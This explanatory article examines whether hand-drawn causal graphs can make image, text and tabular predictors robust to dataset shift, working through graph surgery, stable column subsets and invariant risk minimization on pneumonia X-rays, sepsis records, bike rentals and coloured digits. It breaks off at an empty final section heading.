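# Can hand-specified causal graphs make image and language models robust?

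## Causal graphs, shortcuts, and why pixels and words are hard to place in a graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Epidemiologists routinely use these graphs to reason about data that did not come from experiments. Machine-learning researchers also use them to build predictors that keep working when conditions change. Someone who knows how the data arise draws the graph by hand, marks the arrows for relationships that may change after deployment, and builds a predictor that does not depend on those relationships. Researchers first developed this approach for tables, where every column is a named variable, such as age or blood pressure. It is much less clear whether it can work for photographs, X-rays and written text, because the input is a grid of pixels or a string of words, and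 the variables a person would want to draw are not columns in the data.

### A pneumonia classifier and its hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 films from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two places, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

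Much of the 0.931 had little to do with lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film scores 0.861. Tested on one hospital at a time, the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A second network could easily tell the hospitals apart, identifying the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. A third separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error on the test films. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments, at 41.1% of these portable X-rays on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

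None of this shows directly that the pneumonia network used style. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on films from those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on films from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 films there showed pneumonia. The original pooled network also did no worse in Indiana than networks trained at either hospital alone (0.725 and 0.756). In the natural data, then, the clearest harm was an inflated score on films from the two training hospitals.

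A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in training but stops doing so when conditions change. These networks are from 2018, but the problem persists. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes skin-cancer classifiers that often fail at new clinics, commonly because they rely on the rulers and markings that clinicians leave in the picture.

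### Drawing the graph

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, drew a simple graph for the pneumonia case. It has four variables: the X-ray image X, the label Y (pneumonia or not), the style of the film Z (its orientation and colour scheme), and the hospital department W. Style is the *nuisance factor*, a property of the input that goes along with the label in training but should not influence the prediction. The department is a *latent variable*: it shapes the data, but no column records it. Four arrows connect them:

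- W → Y, because some departments see more pneumonia than others.
- W → Z, because each department has its own equipment and protocols.
- Y → X, because pneumonia changes how the lungs look.
- Z → X, because style changes how the film looks.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the usual test for an arrow from A to B, which is whether forcing A to take different values, with all else held constant, changes how likely the values of B are. Leaving out an arrow is also a strong claim, because it means that A has no direct effect on B. There is no arrow from Z to Y, since inverting the colours of a film does not cause pneumonia.

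The direction of W → Y is debatable, since illness sends people to wards at least as much as being on a ward makes them ill. Reversing the arrow would not change any of the conclusions below, though in other graphs it can.

The graph amounts to a way of writing the joint distribution as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(W, Y, Z, X) = P(W) · P(Y | W) · P(Z | W) · P(X | Y, Z)

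Each factor is a *mechanism*. An *environment* is a setting, here a hospital, with its own version of the distribution. Environments share the graph but differ in some of the mechanisms. A *mechanism shift* is a change in a mechanism between training and deployment. Subbaswamy and colleagues mark the arrow W → Z as the one that may shift.

### Reading associations off the graph

Statisticians use a set of rules called *d-separation* to work out which variables in a graph can be associated. The rules concern paths, meaning any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path can carry an association and a blocked path cannot. Conditioning on a variable, which means looking only at cases that share a value of it, can block a path or open one. Three patterns cover everything:

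- **Chain**, as in department → style → image. The path is open, and conditioning on style blocks it.
- **Common cause**, as in style ← department → pneumonia. This is *confounding*. The path is open although neither end influences the other, and conditioning on the department blocks it.
- **Common effect**, as in pneumonia → image ← style. The image is a *collider*. The path is blocked until somebody conditions on the image, and then it opens.

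The collider pattern, in which two causes share an effect, surprises people. Suppose a lung looks white on an X-ray. Fluid could explain that, and so could an inverted colour scheme, in which air appears white. Learning that the colours are inverted therefore gives us less reason to suspect fluid. Once we know how the image looks, style and disease become informative about each other.

*Selection*, a filter on which examples enter the data, works the same way. If an archive keeps a film only when it shows pneumonia or comes from a portable scanner, every film in it from a fixed scanner shows pneumonia, even if scanner type and pneumonia were unrelated in the hospital. Entry to the archive is a collider, and training on the archive conditions on it.

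Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a prediction of Y is stable, meaning the same in every environment, if the mechanism that generates Y does not change and no open path from the inputs to Y includes an arrow that may shift. In the pneumonia graph, the path image ← style ← department → pneumonia includes the shifting arrow. Nobody recorded the department, so nothing blocks the path, and a predictor trained on the images will learn the association it creates.

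At Mount Sinai, normal colours on a portable film indicated a ward, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, while inverted colours indicated the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. A second hospital could have the same departments and the same rates but invert the ward films instead. Only P(Z | W) would differ. A predictor that had learned the association between colours and pneumonia at Mount Sinai would then adjust its estimate in the wrong direction on every film, while one that took the department as an input would be unaffected.

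But the real hospitals differed in more than style. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted a film as positive even if the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. This changes how Y arises, and a graph that marks only the style arrow does not protect against that change.

### Which way the arrow between image and label points

In this graph the task is *anti-causal* because the model predicts a cause, the disease, from its effect, the image. A *causal* task predicts an effect from its causes. To tell them apart, Castro and colleagues propose imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled, and asking whether the label would have been different. A laboratory result would stay the same, so predicting it from an image is anti-causal. The outline that a radiologist traces around a tumour would change,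 so predicting it from an image is causal.

The pneumonia labels are hard to classify by this test. They came from written radiology reports, and editing the film would have changed the report, which suggests that the task is causal. But radiologists may also know the patient's blood test results, and Castro and colleagues single out labels from reports as a case where the causal direction is hard to establish. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) compromise by treating the true condition as a latent variable with arrows to both the image and the label. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) have two fictional students debate the question. One holds that most image classification is causal, because the machine imitates the people who annotated the pictures. The other replies that this reasoning doesn't apply to an X-ray whose label comes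 from a biopsy.

More films would not resolve this because, as Jones and colleagues point out, for any dataset one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. A person has to supply the direction of causation from knowledge of how the data came about, which is why these graphs are *hand-specified*.

### A pixel is not a variable

Hospital records suit this method comparatively well. A column headed "heart rate" is a meaningful node because doctors know what raises heart rate and what it affects. It easily meets Castro and colleagues' requirements that every node correspond unambiguously to some real or postulated thing and that no two nodes overlap in meaning.

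A pixel doesn't represent the same thing in every image. Zech and colleagues shrank each chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. The same pixel near the corner may show a technician's metal marker in one X-ray, a shoulder in the next and empty background in a third. Changing its value doesn't correspond to any event in the patient or the hospital, so it can't be used to test for an arrow in a causal graph. Words have only slightly more stable meanings. "Light" is praise for a laptop and often a complaint about a meal, and the tone of a review depends more on whole sentences than on any single word.

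Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, observe that most work on causality starts with variables that are already given, whereas raw data give no direct information about them. For images, *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) points out that researchers have to construct the variables from the pixels before they can establish a causal relation, which is a different task from choosing among existing features. Text has the same problem. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, name topic, tone and writing quality as examples of the unlabelled properties that a graph would need, and call listing them all "a herculean task". They instead split a text by causal role, without saying what each part means.

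The variables a person would draw in a causal graph are also mixed together in the input. Lung opacity and colour scheme, for example, both affect the brightness of the same pixels. Style also affects more of the image than the corners where the metal markers sit. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the marker would have left most of the evidence in place.

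The pneumonia graph leaves all this out by giving style its own node, as if the dataset recorded style in a column beside the image. Subbaswamy and colleagues state that their analysis covers methods that work directly on observed variables, not those that learn a representation of the input. With such a column, one could apply graph surgery, which means predicting from a distribution in which the arrows into the shifting variable are removed. Deleting the column would not help, because the image would still contain the style. The actual study had no such column. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the films by hand, after a network had already separated the departments perfectly.

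### What a graph could still contribute

Someone with a causal graph and a set of images or documents could use the graph in three ways, each requiring the nuisance factor in a different form.

The most direct approach is to **select input features**, keeping those with a stable relation to the label and dropping the rest. This is natural for a table. An X-ray first requires a way to turn pixels into separate features, and the 49 regions suggest that a crude attempt would go badly.

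A graph can also help to **choose a constraint on a learned representation**. The network still receives the whole image, but a penalty during training discourages its output from varying with style. This requires an *auxiliary label*, a value of Z recorded for the training films but often unavailable for later ones. The graph helps decide whether scores should be unrelated to style across all films or only among films with the same label. Mount Sinai's wards had more pneumonia, so the constraint across all films would push the network to ignore a true difference between patients, which the constraint within each label would avoid. Veitch and colleagues show that the right constraint depends on whether the task is causal or anti-causal, and in the causal case also on whether confounding or selection links Y and Z. The uncertainty about radiology reports therefore makes it harder to know which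 constraint to use.

The remaining use is to **guide the creation of new training examples**. For example, one can invert a film's colours, keep its label, and train on both versions. The label can stay the same because the graph has no arrow from Z to Y. This method requires a way to change the nuisance factor and nothing else, which is trivial for a colour scheme but hard for the diffuse traces of one hospital's equipment or the tone of a paragraph.

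### The case for learning invariance from data

Many researchers would skip the graph. Arjovsky and colleagues call a meaningful causal graph over pixels "an awkward assumption", arguing that causation holds between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. They add that some of the most dependable regularities in science are hard to express as causal arrows. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature without identifying any of them as the cause. Their alternative, invariant risk minimization, keeps data from different environments separate and looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For the X-rays, that would mean keeping track of which hospital each image came from and using the differences between hospitals to learn what varies. Ordinary pooling discards that information.

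Subbaswamy and colleagues see a drawback in extracting invariance from data. It requires no expert, but it does require datasets that together contain the relevant changes, and it doesn't show users which changes the result will survive. A developer with a graph can specify exactly which changes a prediction should be stable under, such as a change in colour scheme. But this guarantee depends on the graph being correct. One added or reversed arrow can turn a stable prediction into an unstable one, and Butler and colleagues warn that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. Jones and colleagues would answer that every method for correcting a biased dataset rests on causal assumptions, stated or not.

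The disagreement is partly about principle, but for images and text the answer depends on the case. Someone has to measure or construct the hidden variables before a graph over them can be useful. Once those variables are available, a hand-drawn graph may or may not make the model more robust than invariance learned from data would.

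## Predicting sepsis from hospital records: the method where the variables are given

Hospital records already have columns for many of the variables a person would put in a causal graph, but they still contain shortcuts. For example, doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, so the order predicts the disease whatever the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a model of three-year mortality in which, for 68% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more predictive than the result. Ordering habits vary between hospitals and between doctors, so a model that relies on them may fail elsewhere.

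### Dropping columns or cutting arrows

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) introduced graph surgery with a small example. A hospital wants to predict lung cancer (Y) from whether a patient has chest pain (C) and whether they take aspirin (A). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K), which nobody recorded, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. The arrows in the graph are K → Y, K → A, Y → C and A → C.

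The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain are the same at every hospital, but the prescribing policy P(A | K) varies. The modeller represents whatever causes this variation with a *selection node* S, which has an arrow into A. (The name does not refer to filtering the data.) A predictor is stable if Y is independent of S given the inputs, which the modeller can check by d-separation.

One way to pass the check is to keep only a *stable subset* of the columns. In this graph the only stable subset is the empty one, which leaves the model predicting the average risk for every patient. Aspirin is a collider on the path S → A ← K → Y, so using it as an input opens the path. Using chest pain alone also opens the path, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin, and conditioning on an effect of a collider has the same result as conditioning on the collider itself.

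Graph surgery can use both columns. It imagines that someone had simply assigned each patient the aspirin status they actually have, with no policy involved. This is an *intervention*, written do(A), and it removes every arrow into A. In the joint distribution

P(K) · P(Y | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | Y, A)

it deletes the factor P(A | K). Summing what remains over smokers and non-smokers leaves

P(Y) · P(C | Y, A).

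Smoking no longer appears in either factor, so the hospital can estimate both from the columns it has. Dividing the product by its sum over cancer and no cancer gives a probability.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, half of them smokers. Lung cancer affects 20% of the smokers and 4% of the non-smokers, so each hospital has 120 cases. Among patients with cancer, chest pain affects 80% of those not given aspirin and 50% of those given it. Among patients without cancer, the figures are 20% and 10%. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and Hospital 2 does the reverse.

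Each hospital then has 500 patients on aspirin, of whom 84 have cancer at Hospital 1 and 36 at Hospital 2. At Hospital 1, 42 of the 84 patients with cancer have chest pain, as do an average of 41.6 of the 416 without cancer, so a patient on aspirin who has chest pain has a 50% risk of cancer. The same calculation gives 28% at Hospital 2. The surgery predictor divides 0.12 × 0.5 by the sum of 0.12 × 0.5 and 0.88 × 0.1, which gives 41% at both hospitals.

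| Patient with chest pain | True risk, Hospital 1 | True risk, Hospital 2 | Surgery predictor, both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes aspirin | 50% | 28% | 41% |
| Does not take aspirin | 24% | 45% | 35% |

A model trained at Hospital 1 on both chest pain and aspirin would be accurate there but wrong by more than 20 percentage points at Hospital 2. The surgery predictor is wrong by 9 to 13 points at both hospitals. Using chest pain alone gives a risk of 35% at Hospital 1 and 40% at Hospital 2, so dropping aspirin doesn't make the prediction stable.

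Stability can require giving up much more than this. If the hospitals also differed in how lung cancer arises, no subset of columns would be stable, and surgery would have to delete P(Y) as well. The remaining factor, P(C | Y, A), would put the risk for a patient with pain who takes aspirin at 83%, because a calculation without the prevalence assumes that half of patients have cancer.

The full algorithm has four steps:

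1. Draw the graph and add selection nodes.
2. Remove the hidden variables, noting which of the remaining variables share a hidden cause. List the observed variables that a selection node now points to. Surgery has to intervene on all of them.
3. Go through every subset of the other columns and check whether ordinary data are enough to compute the prediction after the intervention. Hidden common causes sometimes make this impossible.
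4. Estimate every version that passes and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training hospitals.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this procedure returns only stable predictors, and that it finds a surgery predictor whenever a stable one exists. Stable subsets are a special case of surgery, so surgery applies to strictly more problems.

### One hospital and a hundred ordering policies

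In their 2022 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to 278,947 patient encounters that began in the emergency department of their institution's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2.3% of them. The data included age, gender, heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, the lactate result, and whether there was a lactate result. Lactate was missing in 89% of encounters. In the graph, demographics and sepsis both influence whether someone orders a lactate test, and the ordering policy may shift.

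The researchers compared four logistic regressions:

- The **unstable model** used every column in the ordinary way.
- The **subset model** dropped the lactate result and the order indicator.
- The **surgery model** used every column but weighted each training encounter by 1/P(order status | sepsis, demographics). Encounters in which the order status was unexpected therefore counted for more, which removed the link between sepsis and ordering from the training data.
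- The **worst-case model** trained against a changing policy, which the algorithm kept adjusting to make the model's errors as large as possible.

To imitate other hospitals, the researchers constructed 100 policies for ordering tests, ranging from testing mostly patients without sepsis to testing mostly patients with it. They then reweighted held-out encounters to match each policy, without changing any patient's values.

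All three stable models beat the unstable one when the test-ordering policy was far from the training policy, with a log odds ratio between sepsis and a test order below 1. (At 0, sepsis makes no difference to ordering.) Closer to the training policy, where an order was still a good sign of sepsis, not all of them did. The models were compared by Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Scores ranged from roughly 0.010 to 0.020, and giving every patient a 2.3% risk would score about 0.022.

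The worst-case model had nearly the same error under every policy. Its highest error was the lowest of the four, but only slightly below the surgery model's. Unlike the worst-case model, the surgery model also improved when orders tracked sepsis closely. When error was measured by log loss instead, the worst-case model was strictly worse than the surgery model. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that surgery might be preferable on average for these data.

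The patients are real, but the hospitals are simulated and differ from the original only in the mechanism that the researchers had marked as unstable. The experiment therefore shows what the method achieves when the graph is right. Butler and colleagues argue that in healthcare several things usually change at once. One of their examples is the redefinition of sepsis, when the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. This changed who counts as having sepsis, and cutting the arrows into the lactate order does not protect against that change.

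### Bike rentals and a real change of season

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria had already tried surgery on a naturally occurring change. They used 17,379 hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme to predict the number of rentals from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. In each of two years, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, for eight test cases in total. They didn't know the true graph, so they proposed one in which the season changes how temperature, humidity and wind speed arise. If that graph is right, no stable subset exists.

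Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases and the highest in two. Its error was lower than ordinary regression's in four cases and higher in the other four. In its best result against regression, surgery had an error of 29.9 and regression had 32.2. In its worst, surgery had 54.8 and regression had 47.7. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that surgery tended to do better than regression where regression did badly, in the third and fourth seasons of each year. This holds for three of those four cases, and the exception is the case where surgery's error was 54.8.

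Anchor regression, which uses data from several seasons and protects against shifts up to a chosen size, was the most consistent method. It had the lowest error, or tied for it, in the other five cases. It doesn't need a full graph, but someone has to choose the maximum size of the shift. On these data, learning from differences between environments worked at least as well as using a hand-drawn graph.

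In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) used the same records to compare average and worst-case performance. This time they used the data to select the stable subset, which consisted of humidity and wind speed. In new seasons, the model with all the columns had a lower average error than the stable model, 51 against 58, but its errors spanned a wider range, 105 against 35. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding a very bad season might accept the stable model's higher average error.

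### Sixteen tables on which using every column won

The most extensive evidence against causal feature selection comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into training and test domains. They sorted the columns of each table using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a column *causal* if it almost certainly influenced the label and it was hard to argue that the label influenced the column. A broader category, *arguably causal*, also included columns that only plausibly influenced the label or where the influence might run both ways.

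For diabetes, 4 of the 25 columns were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Body weight and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people eat and what they weigh. High blood pressure and high cholesterol counted as effects.

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new ones. Models restricted to causal columns did little more than predict the most common label in 7 of the 16 tasks. Causal-column models also lost at least as much accuracy as the models with every column when moved to a new domain, except in one task, where they lost less because they predicted the most common label. In all five tasks where some columns were clearly effects of the label, adding those columns to the causal ones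 improved accuracy in new domains. Invariant risk minimization and related methods did no better than standard models on the arguably causal columns.

The 16 tasks, which include sepsis, do not quite test graph surgery, or even stable subsets, because nobody specified which mechanisms might shift and a stable subset can include effects of the label. In the sepsis task, 5 of the 40 columns were classed as causal. The strict rule excludes anything the disease might plausibly influence. That would rule out vital signs, which the subset model in the sepsis experiment kept.

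One robustness check is harder to dismiss. Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the columns for each task, and only a few, all in one education task, clearly beat the full set. With 40 columns there are about a trillion possible subsets, so 500 is a tiny sample. But one task had only seven columns, which give 127 non-empty subsets, so the check would probably have found a stable subset with a clear advantage there if one existed.

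Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the causal columns in these tables were often not stable. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, many columns labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the label, while many non-causal columns had almost none. In theory, stability is guaranteed only if the model has all the causes of the label, and these tables leave many out. They also give a synthetic example in which the causal model wins if the relation between the label and the non-causal columns reverses at test time, and loses if it doesn't.

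The reply explains the result well, but it gives limited reassurance to someone drawing a graph by hand. Nastl and Hardt consulted the literature and an expert, as a careful modeller would, and many of the relationships they judged causal still shifted. Both sides agree that the theory's assumptions failed in these tables, but they disagree about whether this is evidence against using causal knowledge or against using it only to pick columns.

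### How large a shift has to be

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work through a toy model of skin cancer that makes the trade-off exact. The label has two causes and two symptoms. Between training and deployment, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, in units of the standard deviation of each variable's own noise. The expected squared errors at deployment are:

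- 1 for a model that uses only the two causes;
- 1/2 for a model that uses the causes and the symptom that did not shift;
- 1/3 + t²/9 for a model that uses everything.

The full model beats the best stable subset until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4. The shift must therefore be about twice as large for the causes alone to beat the full model as for the best stable subset to do so. This is consistent with what Nastl and Hardt found if most of their domains differed only moderately.

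A few labelled examples from the new setting can help to choose between the models. Kostin and colleagues prove that more examples are needed when the candidates' errors are closer together. In the toy model, four examples were enough to reject the full model when the shift was large, but not when it was moderate. A new hospital that can label even a few of its own patients may therefore not have to guess in advance whether stability is worth the loss of accuracy.

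Butler and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the reply to Nastl and Hardt, recommend designing each predictor case by case. Their 2026 framework uses graphs largely to work out why a model might fail. In a fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and reweighting the data, the usual statistical correction, doesn't help. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements, which works better than any choice of predictors would.

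### Running the algorithm on an image

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. The four steps of graph surgery are hard to apply to such an image, for different reasons.

To draw a graph with one node per input, the modeller would have to decide, for each of 11.3 billion pairs, whether an arrow connects them. More labour would not make this possible, because single pixels are not meaningful variables. Nastl and Hardt could sort their columns only because the columns had interpretable meanings, which they could look up in medical and social research. There is no literature on what causes the 9,000th value of an X-ray. The modeller can avoid these decisions by giving the whole image one node.

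The pneumonia graph does that, and it has the same shape as the aspirin graph. The hospital department replaces smoking, the style of the film replaces aspirin, and the image replaces chest pain. If every film came with a record of its style, Z, surgery would therefore give the predictor P(Y) · P(X | Y, Z).

Without that record, the second step makes the predictor useless. Surgery can intervene only on observed variables. Once the algorithm removes style from the graph as a hidden variable, the selection node that pointed to style points to the image. Surgery then treats the image as the variable that shifts and cuts every arrow into it, including the one from the disease. Only P(Y) remains. The algorithm reports no failure and returns a perfectly stable predictor that gives every patient the same probability of pneumonia.

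More films of the same kind would not help, because the data lack a column for each film's style. A person can note whether a film has inverted colours in a second or two, but it is much less clear what they should write down for the diffuse traces of a hospital's equipment. The surgery predictor also needs the style of each new film, as well as the styles of the training films.

Searching over subsets of the inputs would not help with images, even with unlimited computation, because the same pixels show both the lungs and the style. Treating the image as one node leaves only two options, to use it or not. The number of subsets is also an obstacle, since for 150,528 inputs it has 45,314 digits. Even tables can require a lot of computation. Kostin and colleagues fitted 512 models to cover every subset in a problem with ten genes, and they note that hidden common causes can leave up to 2^(d/4)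 candidate sets among d columns even when the graph is fully known.

The probabilities still have to be estimated. In the aspirin example, P(C | Y, A) consists of four numbers, but for an image, P(X | Y, Z) has to assign a probability to every possible arrangement of 150,528 values, for each combination of disease and style. Modern image generators can approximate such distributions with enough compute, although a small error in modelling the ribs might outweigh the faint signs of pneumonia.

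The weighting from the sepsis experiment avoids most of that work. Each film is weighted by 1/P(Z | Y), where Z is its recorded style and Y is whether the patient has pneumonia, and an ordinary classifier is trained on the image and style. This requires only the frequency of each style among patients with and without pneumonia, which is easy to count. However, every combination of style and diagnosis must occur in the data. If all the pneumonia films had inverted colours, weighting could not make up for the missing pneumonia films in other styles, and the hospital would have to collect or create them.

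Text is a little closer to a table. Researchers can turn a clinical note into word counts, with a named column for each word, and estimate how often each word occurs for every combination of label and nuisance factor. But a word's meaning still depends on its context, and what changes between hospitals may be a template or a doctor's phrasing, which affects many words at once and has no column of its own.

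## Coloured digits: learning invariance from several environments without a graph

Graph surgery requires the variable that shifts to be recorded in the data, which is rare in image and text collections. These collections do often record where each example came from, such as a hospital or a website. Arjovsky and colleagues propose an alternative, invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses only this record to look for features that predict the label in the same way across all sources. IRM works without a graph and without anyone knowing what the nuisance factor is.

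### A label that colour predicts better than shape

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They built it in three steps:

1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label Y.
3. Colour the image red or green. Red goes with label 1 and green with label 0, but only some of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

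A model that recognises every digit perfectly predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time because of the flipped labels. Colour predicts the label more accurately than that in both training environments, but it is wrong nine times out of ten at test.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the environments and minimizes the average error. The table gives the accuracy that Arjovsky and colleagues report, averaged over ten runs.

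| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% at test, so the ERM network relied mostly on colour. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher at test.

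The greyscale model did better still, and it is what a person with a causal graph would have built. The graph is digit → label → colour, with label → colour marked as the arrow that may shift, so the person would remove the colour. IRM scored about six points lower because it was not told that colour was the problem. This is an unusually easy case for the graph, though, because colour can be removed from these images without changing the digit's shape.

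### The constraint and its cheaper substitute

IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower error than w.

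For the usual measures of error, and with no restriction on w, this condition means that an image with given features must have the same average label in every training environment. The construction of the dataset shows which features qualify. (The figures treat low and high digits as equally common.)

| Chance that the label is 1 when the image shows | 80% environment | 90% environment | Test environment |
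|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| A digit from 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A digit from 5 to 9, in red | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| A digit from 5 to 9, in green | 43% | 25% | 96% |

A classifier that receives only the colour should assign a red image an 80% probability of having the label associated with red in one training environment, and 90% in the other. No single classifier is optimal in both, so the constraint excludes colour. Using colour and digit together also violates the constraint, but using the digit alone satisfies it. A representation that discards everything would satisfy it too, so the objective also minimizes the error.

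Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier in each environment for every candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It treats the network's output Φ as the prediction, multiplies it by a number w that stays fixed at 1, and penalizes the slope of the error with respect to that number:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

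If the slope is not zero, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment, so the current predictions are not optimal there. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalises a nonzero slope, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

If labels and colours are coded as +1 and −1 and error is half the squared difference, the best colour-only predictor for the pooled data outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. The best outputs would be ±0.6 in the 80% environment and ±0.8 in the 90% environment, so the slopes are +0.07 and −0.07 respectively. The best digit-only predictor outputs 0.5 or −0.5, which is optimal in both environments, so both of its slopes are zero. But the colour predictor's errors add up to 0.51 and the digit predictor's to 0.75. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the digit predictor only if λ is above about 24, and the training data don't determine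 what λ should be.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes several variants of IRM, including risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020. REx penalizes the variance of the error across environments. In the example above, the colour predictor's errors are 0.325 and 0.185, while the digit predictor's error is 0.375 in both environments, so REx would also favour the digit if the penalty had enough weight. But REx relies on a good predictor being equally accurate everywhere. If one hospital's labels are noisier than another's, the right predictor has a different error at each, and REx penalizes it. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to tolerate such differences in noise.

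### How many environments it takes

IRM can discard a shortcut only if its strength differs between the training environments. When there are several shortcuts, the differences can cancel.

Suppose images have two shortcuts, colour and border width, and each equals the label multiplied by some strength, plus random noise of the same size. In one environment colour has a strength of 1 and border width a strength of 2, and in another the strengths are swapped. The sum of the two shortcuts has a strength of 3 in both environments. A classifier that uses this sum is optimal in both and satisfies the constraint, although it relies only on shortcuts. A third environment in which both strengths are 1 would expose it, because the sum would have a strength of 2.

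Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for data in which the features are normally distributed and the input is a linear mixture of them. IRM finds the best shortcut-free predictor when there are more environments than shortcut features. Otherwise, the lowest-error predictor that satisfies the constraint uses shortcuts, provided that no environment's pattern of shortcut strengths is a combination of the others'. If the shortcuts are strong enough, a predictor that uses only shortcuts can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the shortcut-free one.

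Coloured digits have two environments and only one shortcut, which makes invariance easier to learn. The ratio is likely to be much worse for chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues had films from three sources, and most regions of a film were enough to identify the hospital, which suggests that the films contain well over three distinct shortcuts.

When the input is a nonlinear mixture, as in any photograph, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the shortcuts on inputs typical of a training environment and uses them on all others. With many shortcut features, almost every training example is typical, so the penalty is close to zero and the predictor looks invariant. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost no input is typical, and the predictor behaves like one trained in the ordinary way. If the shortcuts have also reversed,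 it is wrong on nearly every input. The same argument applies to REx and the other variants.

This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but training a network may not produce one, and on coloured digits it evidently did not. Even so, the proof removes the guarantee that would have justified using IRM on an unfamiliar problem, where nobody can check the answer against how the dataset was built.

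### When the slope penalty keeps the colour

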